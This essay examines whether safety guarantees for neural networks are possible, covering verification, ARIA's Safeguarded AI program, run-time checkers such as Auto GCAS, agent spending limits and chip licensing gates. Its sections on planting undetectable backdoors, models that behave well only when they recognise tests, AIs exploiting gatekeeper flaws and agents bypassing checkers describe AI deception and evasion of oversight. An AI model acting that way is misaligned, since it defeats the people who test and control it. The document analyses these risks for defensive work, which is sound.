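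Nobody has a formula for what makes a picture show a stop sign, so researchers usually prove instead that small changes to a particular picture won't change the network's answer. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook by Aws Albarghouthi, notes that most work in the field had been on this kind of property. Such a proof is useful against someone who alters images to fool a classifier, but it does not show that the original answer was right. If a network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a valid proof may show that it will make the same mistake on every similar picture.

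Harmful advice is harder still to specify. "Take two tablets" may be good advice for one patient and dangerous for another, depending on the drug, the patient's other medicines and what the patient does next. Whether advice is harmful is therefore not a simple function of its words, and there are no inequalities for it like those for ACAS Xu. Researchers disagree about whether anyone could ever specify such harms mathematically.

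The closest attempt is safeNLP, a set of competition problems. It uses sentences about harmful medical advice, and others in which people ask a chatbot whether it is human. A language model converts each sentence to a list of 30 numbers, and a tiny network with about 4,000 learned numbers sorts the lists into two classes. To represent different wordings of a sentence, the researchers generate rewordings, convert them too, and draw the smallest box that contains all the resulting points. The property to be proved is that the tiny network puts every point in the box in the correct class.

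The best tools settled all 1,080 of these problems, proving 418 and finding counterexamples to 662. But a counterexample is a point in the box, and there may be no sentence that produces it. A proof does not cover rewordings that fall outside the box, the language model that produced the numbers, or the human judgments about which sentences belong in which class. The mathematics is sound, but what counts as "harmful" depends entirely on those judgments and on the examples the researchers chose.

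*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) points out that most current guarantees for large language models cover software placed around the model, statistics over a set of prompts, test results or records of the model's actions, rather than the worst case of the transformer's own calculation. For example, Erase-and-Check, by Kumar and colleagues, protects against attackers who add misleading text to a harmful request. It erases parts of the request in turn, sends each shortened version to a filter, and refuses the whole request if the filter rejects any version. If the filter would have rejected the original request, then adding a limited amount of text cannot get it through, because one of the shortened versions is the original. The proof holds for any filter, even an inaccurate one, but the filter still has to learn from examples which requests are harmful.

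## Can safety claims about neural networks rest on first principles?

Anyone who has a neural network's learned weights can calculate its output for any input, but we lack a short argument showing that a safety property follows from that arithmetic.

Engineers don't derive a capacitor's failure temperature from the motion of its atoms either. They measure it. The measurement holds even in fires nobody imagined, because fires that differ in fuel, wind and duration still affect the capacitor mainly by heating it. Temperature therefore captures almost everything about a fire that matters. The measurement also applies to other capacitors made of the same materials, because they fail at nearly the same temperature.

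Neither reason has a known counterpart in a large network. A request reaches a language model as thousands of numbers, and nobody has found a single quantity, like temperature, that determines whether the answer will be harmful. Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting points may also respond differently to an unusual request, so a test of one is weak evidence about the other.

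### The case for guarantees

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that proof is the only way to be certain of controlling an AI more capable than people. Such an AI might find any weakness in its safeguards, but it can't prove a false theorem. Proofs are also much easier to check than to find. The checker for MetaMath, a language for mathematical proofs, has only 300 lines of code. People could therefore let an untrusted AI write a program and a proof that it is safe, as long as they keep control of the specification and the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend this to hardware, so that a DNA synthesizer or a drone wouldn't run without a valid proof.

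Some proponents of provably safe AI don't expect to prove much about neural networks directly, because the inner workings of language models look "far too messy". They would use networks to discover useful methods and then turn those methods into ordinary code. The talk *Provably Safe AI* gives a toy example in which an automated tool studied a network that had learned to add and wrote a Python program that did the same thing. The researchers then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including numbers outside the training data. The proof covers the Python program, so engineers could discard the network and run the program instead. But addition has an exact definition and a short program, and nobody has shown that a short program can judge medical advice.

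Tegmark and Omohundro also use a theorem of Gödel's to argue that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. This is sound in principle, because a computer has a finite number of states. But a proof can be too long for anyone to find, and the theorem doesn't show that useful systems have shorter ones.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a broader framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification in the world model, such as a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. The proofs about aircraft collision-avoidance networks covered only the advice a network gives for each input, while this framework is meant to cover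 what happens afterwards.

A strong link's safety argument fits the framework well. The world model consists of the laws of heat and the measured temperatures at which the two links fail, and the specification is that the weak link must fail first. Verification means comparing the two temperatures, allowing for uneven heating. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide, from no model at all, through trained simulators that nobody can interpret, to models formally verified as sound simplifications of physical laws. The strong link's model is close to the last kind, and so far nobody has a similar model of a chatbot's effect on its users.

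### Modeling the world and defining harm

Tegmark and Omohundro want AI systems for biochemical design to produce only designs that are provably safe for humans. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* explains that biology is far from supporting such a proof. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complex. A maintainer of the software-testing library Hypothesis estimates in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal requires about a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

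In a comment on the *Limitations* essay, a reader objects that advocates also have narrower goals, such as a synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That seems feasible, because engineers could specify the forbidden sequences without modeling a human body. But the guarantee would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list, whereas the safety argument for a strong link does not depend on such a list.

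Some skeptics doubt the physics as well. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that a proof could lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are accurate under ordinary conditions, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. They are right, and strong links depend on the same assumption. The difficulty is predicting a person's reaction to a paragraph of advice from the laws of physics.

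Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. They would include the model's uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model will be safe in reality over *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only 37 percent. Guaranteeing a failure rate of at most one in a million over the same plan would require justifying an ε of about one in a billion.

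One proposal for handling human behavior is to model a whole range of things people might do and prove that the system is safe for all of them. This works well for a robot arm that cannot reach outside its cage, because it can't hit people outside wherever they walk. It works badly for a chatbot, because someone could use almost any useful answer to do harm.

They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably, accurate world models must be possible, but this doesn't follow. A planner needs a model good enough for one plan to succeed, and it can correct mistakes along the way, whereas a safety proof needs a model that includes every way a plan could cause harm.

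Their last reply is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* thinks this only moves the problem, and would rather examine the threats directly. Stating assumptions is useful when people can check them, as the seL4 developers did when they audited the code outside their proofs. A model of the world economy would be much harder to audit.

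Researchers may be able to train world models that are easier to check. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model and build a simplified, symbolic version of it for formal analysis, with a measured error between the two. But accurate prediction alone does not make an agent safe. Yu's survey of 163 works, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), concludes that errors in memory, planning or feedback can also lead to unsafe decisions.

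Harm is as hard to define here as in proofs about a network's outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications together, or using a neural network to define a human concept within a logical formula. But if a network determines what counts as an injury, the proof is only as good as that network's classifications, and the argument again depends on a learned component.

### The cost of proofs

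*Formal Verification is Overrated* also argues that even a small language model, with a few billion learned numbers, is far too large for verification tools to analyze usefully. The largest network in the 2026 verification competition was much smaller than that.

AI has already greatly reduced the work needed to prove things about ordinary software, as the work on Signal's encryption code showed. It may not do the same for neural networks, because a proof about ordinary code can follow the programmers' reasoning, while a network's learned numbers provide no similar reasoning to follow.

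Dalrymple and colleagues offer a way around this, since their framework can apply to an AI's outputs instead of its internal workings. A "gatekeeper" would check each plan the AI proposes and allow only those with a valid proof of safety. The gatekeeper resembles a strong link, except that the AI itself produces the proof, while a strong link's signal has to come from outside. Safety therefore depends on the gatekeeper's specification and world model, and an AI that searches hard for plans with valid proofs may find one that exploits a mistake in either.

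For some machines, a short mathematical argument can cover a neural network directly. Let *x* be a machine's distance from its target position, negative on one side and positive on the other. Suppose physics gives its next position as 0.5*x* + *u*, where *u* is the network's correction, and a verification tool proves that |*u*| is at most 0.4|*x*| whenever |*x*| is at most 10. Then

|next position| ≤ 0.5|*x*| + 0.4|*x*| = 0.9|*x*|

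A machine that starts within 10 units of its target will therefore always stay within 10 units. A reviewer can follow this argument in a minute, and it covers every starting point in that range.

The argument works because |*x*| can only shrink. For complicated machines, engineers can train a second network to find a quantity with a similar property and then check the result. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann calls such quantities neural certificates and notes that checking one takes far less work than finding it. They are probably the closest thing to a melting-point argument for a learned component. But they require a reliable law for how the machine moves, and there is no such law for conversations.

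### What ARIA's program has produced

Dalrymple was the first director of the largest public test of these ideas, a program at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The program began in mid-2024 and is due to end in 2027, with a budget of £59 million according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work, such as balancing power grids, under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

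Most of its early work was theoretical. ARIA lists 22 projects on the mathematics of world models, specifications and proofs, which are together intended to produce a single dissertation-length definition of the necessary languages. On the practical side, a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of how those chains operate.

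The program then changed direction. In November 2025 it stopped the competition for £18 million of machine-learning research. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the required abilities soon anyway. In 2026 ARIA also dropped a planned second round of work on physical systems, saying that the pace of AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not be made openly available. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

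The program now focuses on proof tools and cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to find out whether AI can help prove the security of production-grade software and hardware. In September 2026 ARIA opened another call for proposals.

None of the results that ARIA describes guarantees the safety of a general-purpose neural network. The new projects mostly use AI to prove things about conventional systems, where seL4 has already shown that proof works. This change of aim leaves the original idea largely untested. It is not evidence that the idea is impossible, because ARIA's stated reason was the speed of AI progress rather than a failure of the mathematics.

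### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Examining a network's numbers is not a reliable substitute for proving it safe. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that finding a hidden danger this way can be computationally infeasible. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a network that approves or rejects loans. The company plants a backdoor, which lets anyone with a secret key get a loan approved by changing a few insignificant digits in the application.

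One of their methods works on any model and uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model checks each input for a hidden valid signature and changes its output if it finds one. Someone who can only submit inputs has no practical way to find even one on which the altered model and the original differ. Someone who can read the model's internals might notice the signature check.

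Their other method hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the network's numbers and its training data. The attacker follows the normal training procedure but replaces its random starting numbers with ones that only look random. To detect the difference, an inspector would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of random ReLUs. The proof doesn't cover a language model trained in the usual way.

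This result also limits verification tools. Suppose a training method is meant to produce networks that small changes to the input cannot fool, but an attacker can plant undetectable backdoors in them. A fast tool that never gives a false proof could not prove that the networks without backdoors resist such changes. If it could, its failure on the networks with backdoors would reveal them. But if a tool does prove that a particular network resists all changes up to a certain size, that network has no backdoor that works with changes of that size. Developers therefore have good reason to design a network and its proof together.

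Goldwasser and colleagues suggest defenses that don't require finding the backdoor. The customer can supply the random starting numbers and demand proof that the company used them correctly. The customer can also add noise to each input, as in randomized smoothing, but this works only if they know roughly how large a change the backdoor needs. A little extra training may not help, because the signature-based backdoors can survive it.

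*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers a weaker attacker, who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. The network has to learn from those examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with the same number of labeled examples could run the same training and learn to recognize the triggers too. So if a trigger is too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker can't install it this way.

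Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's rose together when the trigger depended on one secret position in the input, and both stayed at chance when the trigger was cryptographically hard to learn. The theorem assumes that the defender already has labeled examples of triggers, which may be very hard to get. It also doesn't apply to an attacker who writes a backdoor directly into the network's parameters.

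A developer who trains its own model and controls the random numbers can treat planted backdoors mainly as a security problem. But Goldwasser and colleagues showed that full access to a network is not always enough to find out what it might do.

### Could learning have its own laws?

Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade. They hope a rigorous theory of how neural networks generalize could similarly let engineers extend test results to new situations. This is a reasonable middle position, since it doesn't require a complete proof about each network or rely on testing alone.

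Learning theory already has exact laws, but safety claims can't yet rest on them. One law gives the number of examples that guarantees an error rate of at most ε. Ignoring smaller factors, it is about *d*/ε, where *d* measures how many different patterns the network could represent. If *d* is a billion and ε is one in a million, that is about 10¹⁵ examples. Kaneko calls such limits loose for current language models. A tighter law of the same kind would still give only an average error for inputs from the same source as the training examples, and the inputs in an accident come from a different source.

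Scaling laws are more useful for prediction. These are formulas, fitted to experiments, that describe how a model's average error falls as developers add learned numbers, data and computing power. One common form is

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α

where *L* is the average error, *N* is the number of learned numbers, and *E*, *A* and α come from the data. Such a formula can predict a larger model's average error before anyone trains it, but an average can hide a disaster. If each of a billion answers has an error between 0 and 10, a single terrible answer can change the average by no more than 0.00000001.

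Scaling laws are not enough to support a safety claim because they describe averages, and a single unusual answer from a model can be the accident. Melting also results from the average behavior of many atoms, but that average is enough to predict that a capacitor will fail in a fire, because one unusual atom cannot keep it working.

Interpretability research might eventually produce a better law. Researchers would have to find a measurable quantity inside the network, comparable to temperature, that must cross a threshold before the network can cause a certain harm, and explain why this holds for every input. The work on compact proofs showed that current explanations of networks are not complete enough for this.

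### Safety cases and tests that a model can recognize

Developers who cannot prove that a model is safe can still make a structured argument for releasing it, called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries, and the Sizewell B reactor needed one for its software. A safety case can use any kind of evidence, so its strength depends on the evidence used.

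Safety claims about the most advanced AI models rest mainly on empirical evidence. Developers test whether a model can do something dangerous, and hire people to try to get past its safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks from its released models and, in some cases, from internal models that might circumvent oversight. When it announced this document in May, OpenAI (2026) said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. Such assessments are worthwhile, but they protect people only from the dangers that assessors find. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though its developers had evaluated it for months.

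Some developers also classify models by level. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the AI Safety Levels that Anthropic introduced in 2023 to industrial safety integrity levels (SILs). The resemblance is limited, because a SIL sets a permitted probability of failure, while Anthropic's levels described how dangerous a model's abilities were.

Even a favorable test result supports a weaker claim than it seems to. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing help, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. By the 3/*p* rule, the result supports only a rate below about three per million miles, with 95 percent confidence. They add that the rate could change if other drivers became more aggressive around such cars.

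A model that recognizes tests weakens the evidence much further. Suppose it misbehaves with probability *p* in real use but always behaves well when it recognizes a test, which happens with probability *q*. The chance that a test reveals the problem is then only *p*(1 − *q*). After *n* tests without a failure, the 95 percent limit on *p* becomes

*p* ≤ 3 / [*n*(1 − *q*)]

If the model never recognizes a test, 3,000 tests without a failure support an upper limit of one in a thousand on its failure rate. If it recognizes 99 percent of the tests, that limit rises to one in ten. If it recognizes 99.9 percent, the results don't support any limit.

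Testers would also have to know *q*, and a model that hides its behavior may hide *q* too. More realistic tests would reduce *q*, just as Epifanovskaya's permanent sensors would make test weapons look more like real ones. But a more capable model may detect smaller differences between tests and real use. Researchers can look inside the network for signs that it has detected a test, though Goldwasser and colleagues' result is a reason not to rely on inspection alone.

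Tests can confirm the premises of a strong link's safety argument because the physics of a crash or fire doesn't depend on whether it is a test. A capacitor, for example, melts at the same temperature in a test as in an accident. Tests of a neural network can confirm the premises of its safety argument only if engineers have a reason, apart from the test results, to believe that the network will behave the same way in use.

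## Simple checkers around learned controllers

Engineers can limit the effects of a network they can't predict by putting a simple checker between it and the machine. The checker passes on the network's commands as long as the machine can still recover from them, and takes over just before recovery becomes impossible. The safety argument then covers the checker and the machine, with no assumptions about the network.

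### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha of the University of Illinois described this design in a 2001 paper called "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". An untrusted controller, which can be anything, including a neural network or a person, does the normal work. A much simpler trusted controller only has to keep the machine safe, and a switch connects one of the two to the machine. Crenshaw (2008) writes that this design, known as the Simplex architecture, combines the safety of the trusted controller with the features of the untrusted one.

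It is difficult to know when to switch to the trusted controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. A state is therefore safe only if the trusted controller could prevent an accident from then on.

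At each step, the checker predicts where the network's next command would take the machine. If the predicted state is safe, the command goes through. If not, the checker substitutes the trusted controller's command, which always leads from one safe state to another. A machine that starts in a safe state therefore stays in one. This argument is short, like the one for a strong link, and it covers every command the network could issue. Engineers can also retrain the network without redoing the argument.

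A machine may be too complicated for anyone to describe all its safe states in advance. The checker can instead simulate a recovery from the predicted state and see whether it ends in a state known to be safe. Hobbs and colleagues point out that even the recovery plan can come from an untrusted program, as long as the checker tests each plan and keeps the last one that passed. The safety argument then depends on the accuracy of the simulation, which tends to get worse as the recovery takes longer.

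### The aviation standard

In aviation this approach is called run-time assurance. The current standard is F3269-21, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which the standards body developed mainly for unmanned aircraft. It calls the untrusted part the "complex function" and surrounds it with four parts that engineers must verify:

- The input manager checks incoming data, including whether independent measurements agree with each other.
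- The safety monitor watches the aircraft, the complex function or both, and looks for a crossed threshold.
- The recovery function produces commands meant to keep the aircraft in a safe state.
- The switch passes on whichever output the monitor selects.

Crossing the monitor's threshold only starts a recovery. The threshold is separate from the limit that the aircraft must never exceed, and crossing that limit counts as a failure of the whole system.

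The standard's appendices include examples with a machine-learning autopilot and a neural network that adapts an aircraft's flight controls. A separate safety assessment, not the standard, determines how rigorously engineers must verify the four parts. Under the standard, engineers still have the burden of proof, but for something smaller than the network.

### A vehicle and a wall

Suppose a network drives a vehicle toward a wall at 20 m/s, and the brakes can slow the vehicle by 8 m/s². The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration:

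20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m

If the brakes take half a second to respond, the vehicle travels another 10 m, so it needs 35 m to stop. The checker therefore brakes at 35 m, regardless of the network's output.

This figure assumes that the vehicle doesn't speed up during the half second. If the network keeps accelerating the vehicle at 3 m/s² until the brakes respond, the vehicle reaches 21.5 m/s and needs about 39 m to stop. The checker must therefore either cut the power immediately or start braking earlier. A checker that measures only every tenth of a second needs about 2 m more.

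The calculation also depends on the road. If rain halves the deceleration to 4 m/s², the vehicle needs 60 m to stop, and if it starts to brake 35 m from the wall, it will hit the wall at about 14 m/s. The checker would fail despite its correct logic because it assumed the wrong deceleration.

### The control barrier condition

A checker that can only choose between the network's command and full braking may switch rapidly back and forth, which wears out the brakes and is unpleasant for passengers. A control barrier function allows it to adjust the command gradually. This is a number *h*(*x*), calculated from the machine's state *x*, that is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. The checker accepts a command *u* only if

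d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*(*x*))

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. If the machine moves according to d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, the condition becomes

∇*h*(*x*) · [*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*] + α(*h*(*x*)) ≥ 0

Far from the edge, *h* can fall quickly, so the checker accepts almost any command, but at the edge *h* must not fall at all. When the network's command breaks this condition, the checker uses the closest command that satisfies it.

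For the vehicle, let *d* be the distance to the wall, *v* the speed and *u* the acceleration. Without the delay, the vehicle is safe if *d* is at least *v*²/16, so

*h* = *d* − *v*²/16

The distance shrinks at rate *v* and the speed changes at rate *u*, which gives d*h*/d*t* = −*v* − *vu*/8. With the simplest choice, α(*h*) = *h*, the condition becomes *u* ≤ 8*h*/*v* − 8. At 20 m/s it gives these limits:

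| Distance to wall | *h* | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 65 m | 40 | 8 m/s² |
| 45 m | 20 | 0 |
| 35 m | 10 | −4 m/s² |
| 25 m | 0 | −8 m/s² |

The checker allows for the half-second delay by applying the formula to the distance and speed the vehicle will have when the command takes effect. At a steady 20 m/s, a vehicle 35 m away will be 25 m away by then, so the checker has to order full braking at 35 m.

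The condition is useful only if the machine can always satisfy it. Here full braking always satisfies it, but for more complicated machines, finding a suitable *h* is the main difficulty. Hobbs and colleagues say that barrier functions remove the rapid switching. But *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists such switching as a problem with barrier functions too, along with the computation they need at every step. It favors the Simplex architecture when time and computing power are limited.

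### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has protected American F-16 pilots in this way since 2014. The pilot takes the place of the untrusted controller. The system continually predicts the path of a recovery maneuver and compares it with a map of the terrain. When that path comes within a safety margin of the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

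In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves involving 13 pilots. For comparison, 34 F-16s hit the ground while under control between 1992 and 2004, killing 24 people, according to DefenceTalk. The F-35 received the system in 2019, and the Navy will begin installing it on two more types of aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

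This is strong evidence that a simple checker can prevent real crashes, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because we would also need to know how often the system should have acted and didn't. AFRL says the system can prevent 98 percent of these F-16 crashes, which still leaves one in 50. In one series of flight tests, it made about 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Even if all of them succeeded, the 3/*p* rule would support a claim of only about one failure in 530, short of the one in a thousand that weapon designers want from a single safety subsystem.

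Auto GCAS's record also comes from human pilots. Most of it should apply to a network, because Auto GCAS doesn't rely on a model of the pilot's behavior. But a pilot very rarely needs rescuing, while a badly trained network might reach the limit every few minutes, giving the checker many more chances to fail.

The Robotarium, a laboratory that lets outsiders run small robots over the internet, is closer to that case. Its operators treat each visitor's program as an untrusted black box and use barrier functions to keep the robots from colliding. However, the worst outcome is a damaged robot.

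Auto GCAS also has priorities that a strong link's designers would not accept. Its first requirement is to do no harm, its second is not to interfere with the pilot, and its third is to prevent collisions. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. The system does not act during landings and refueling, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), a former F-16 instructor in Taiwan warns that it cannot act if the aircraft's mission computer, which supplies its data, breaks down.

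These are sensible choices for an aircraft. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. But the system stops protecting the aircraft when its supporting equipment fails, whereas a strong link stays in its safe position.

### Where checkers fail

A checker can fail if its measurements are wrong. If the vehicle's sensor overstates the distance by 5 m, the checker brakes at 30 m instead of 35 m, and the vehicle hits the wall at about 9 m/s. A second sensor can reveal the error, unless fog affects both. Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a digital terrain database, as AFRL notes, so an error in either could make it pull up too late.

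Some machines have no safe state to fall back on. An airplane in flight can't stop the way a car can. Engineers can have it circle at a safe height, but only until the fuel runs low. Two safety limits can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted area. A system that deals with the most urgent danger first may avoid the ground by crossing the boundary.

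A series of permitted steps can also lead to an accident. Suppose the network keeps driving the vehicle fast toward obstacles and braking hard. The checker permits every approach because the vehicle can still stop, but the brakes get hotter each time. Eventually they can no longer slow the vehicle by 8 m/s², and the next approach ends in a crash. Engineers can prevent this by including brake temperature in the state *x*, much as Hobbs and colleagues include remaining fuel in a spacecraft's state. The argument works without a list of the network's possible commands, but engineers still have to anticipate the ways the machine can change.

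Finally, the checker is usually software. It may be small enough for a proof like seL4's, which is a great advantage over trying to verify the network. But like an industrial trip, it is an active protection that a fire could disable. If it shares a processor or power supply with the network, one fault can affect both. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that a checker adds parts that can fail and gives attackers more targets. They advise against using one where a simple controller could do the whole job.

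### Language-model agents

A language-model agent uses a language model to choose and carry out actions, such as sending messages, running code or buying things. A checker for its messages would need something to replace *d* and *v*. The vehicle's checker can act in time because the distance from the wall is measurable and physics limits how fast that distance can shrink. There is no comparable measure of how far a safe message is from a harmful one, and changing one digit in a dose can make good advice deadly.

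Developers can train a second network to score messages for harm and block those with high scores. This is often worthwhile, but the safety argument would again depend on a learned component.

Finding a fallback is easier, since withholding a message is usually safe, though not always in an emergency. Deciding which steps to permit is much harder, because someone can divide a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions and ask them in separate conversations or of different models. Catching this would require knowing what the person has already learned and intends to do, and a checker can't measure either.

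Checkers work much better for actions with a quantity that someone can measure and limit, such as payments. Let *L* be the most an agent may spend in 24 hours and *S* the amount it has already spent. Then *h* = *L* − *S* is the money left, and the checker allows a payment only if it is no larger than *h*. This keeps *h* at or above zero, so the total spent can never exceed *L*, whatever the agent proposes.

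Even a simple spending limit has to be specified carefully. A limit of $100 per payment would still allow 1,000 payments, or $100,000. If a daily limit of $500 resets at midnight, the agent can spend $1,000 within a few minutes, so the limit should apply to any 24-hour period. Two payments of $300 that arrive together might both pass unless the checker reserves the money for the first before it considers the second.

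A checker can limit valve commands in much the same way as it limits the vehicle's speed. If a tank holds 1,000 liters, fills at no more than 10 liters a second and has an inlet valve that takes five seconds to close, the checker must begin closing the valve at 950 liters. Engineers still have to choose the right fallback for each valve, because shutting off fuel is usually safe but shutting off cooling water may not be.

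Developers can also restrict which files an agent may delete, which computers it may contact and how many emails it may send in an hour. These limits cap the damage, but they apply regardless of an action's purpose. An agent allowed to send ten emails an hour can send ten fraudulent ones, and a payment within the limit can still go to a swindler. A list of approved recipients helps, and the checker can hold larger payments until a person approves them.

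None of these limits works if the agent can bypass or change it. An agent that knows the bank password can pay without going through the checker, and one that can run code on the checker's computer may be able to change *L*. The checker should therefore run on a separate machine and hold the only copy of the password.

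## Hardware authorization gates for AI systems

An AI agent may get around a checker on its payments, but it can't run without chips. Some researchers therefore propose chips with a built-in authorization gate that would block all computation until it receives valid approval from outside. Nuclear weapons already depend on outside approval, and several governments have promised that a human will continue to give that approval.

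### How a chip could refuse to run

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a simple version called offline licensing. It relies on digital signatures. A regulator signs each license with a private key, and the chip checks the signature with a matching public key, which cannot produce signatures of its own. The chip would work as follows:

1. When the power comes on, the chip checks that its manufacturer signed the firmware. Altered firmware will not start. A counter that can only go up sets the oldest version the chip accepts, so the owner cannot return to firmware without licensing.
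2. The chip reads the regulator's public key from the firmware. The manufacturer's signature covers this key too, so the owner cannot substitute another one.
3. The chip looks in its memory for a license, a small file with the chip's identity number, a license number and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace the chip's work.
4. It accepts the license only if the signature is valid, the identity number is its own, the allowance is plausible and the license number is higher than any it has used before.
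5. It records the license number, adds the allowance to a meter and starts work.
6. Each clock cycle lowers the meter. At zero the chip halts and looks for another license.

If the chip finds no valid license, it reports this and refuses to compute anything.

Petrie's sample license allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. A chip running at two billion cycles a second would use them up in just under six days, so a regulator could halt it within a week by not renewing the license. Stopping it sooner would require another mechanism. An owner who had saved ten unused licenses could keep the chip running for about two months. To prevent this, Petrie suggests that regulators require signed proof from the chip that it has used its old licenses before they issue new ones.

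The chip also needs a record of used licenses that its owner cannot erase. Petrie would keep this record in tiny fuses that can each change only once, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each license uses one fuse and the chip has to last five years, 100 fuses allow licenses of about 18 days and 20 fuses allow licenses of about three months. Longer licenses make a halt slower. Alternatively, the chip could create a random number at each start and wait for the regulator to sign it. Old approvals would then be useless, but the chip could not start without contacting the regulator.

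*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes counting arithmetic operations instead of clock cycles, which measures the size of a training run more directly. Under one option in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a chip with an expired license would keep running at reduced capacity.

### Licenses and unique signals

Like a unique signal, a license must arrive from outside before the gate opens, and an accident is extremely unlikely to produce a valid signature. A power failure is also safe, as it is for a strong link, because a chip without power computes nothing.

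Unlike the equipment that carries a unique signal, the chip has to store the regulator's public key to check the license. Changing that key would require new firmware in every chip, so the design fails Brewer's test for stored signals. But storing the key is not a serious weakness, because the key, like the strong link's steel teeth, can check a signal but not produce one.

A more important difference is that a unique signal physically moves the strong link's mechanism, while a license only changes the result of a check. The chip already contains everything else it needs to compute, so if a fault or an attacker makes it skip the check, it works normally. McGovney and Jensen's design avoids this weakness.

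Chip licensing is meant to stop determined adversaries, whom the safety claim for a strong link excludes. An adversary would look for a way around the signature check rather than try to guess a signature, so the tiny odds of a correct guess are little evidence that the gate is secure.

### The main proposals

Petrie built on two reports from 2024. Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, proposed offline licensing and a way to limit how many chips can work together at high speed. The limit would make large training runs difficult without restricting smaller uses. In *Secure, Governable Chips*, the think tank CNAS (2024) recommended a dedicated security module that ties the chip's operation to a periodically renewed license key from the manufacturer or a regulator. CNAS would use such licenses mainly for data-center chips, for example when an owner has obtained them illegally or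 refuses a legally required inspection. Petrie's firmware version would be quicker to introduce because it could use security features that some chips already have.

A single firmware check also gives a physical attacker a single target. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each new chip, each of which would check for a current authorization. An attacker would have far more to disable, but the extra blocks would not help if they all shared a design flaw or accepted the same stolen key. As with copies of a program, multiplying the blocks' individual failure rates would therefore not give the probability that they all fail.

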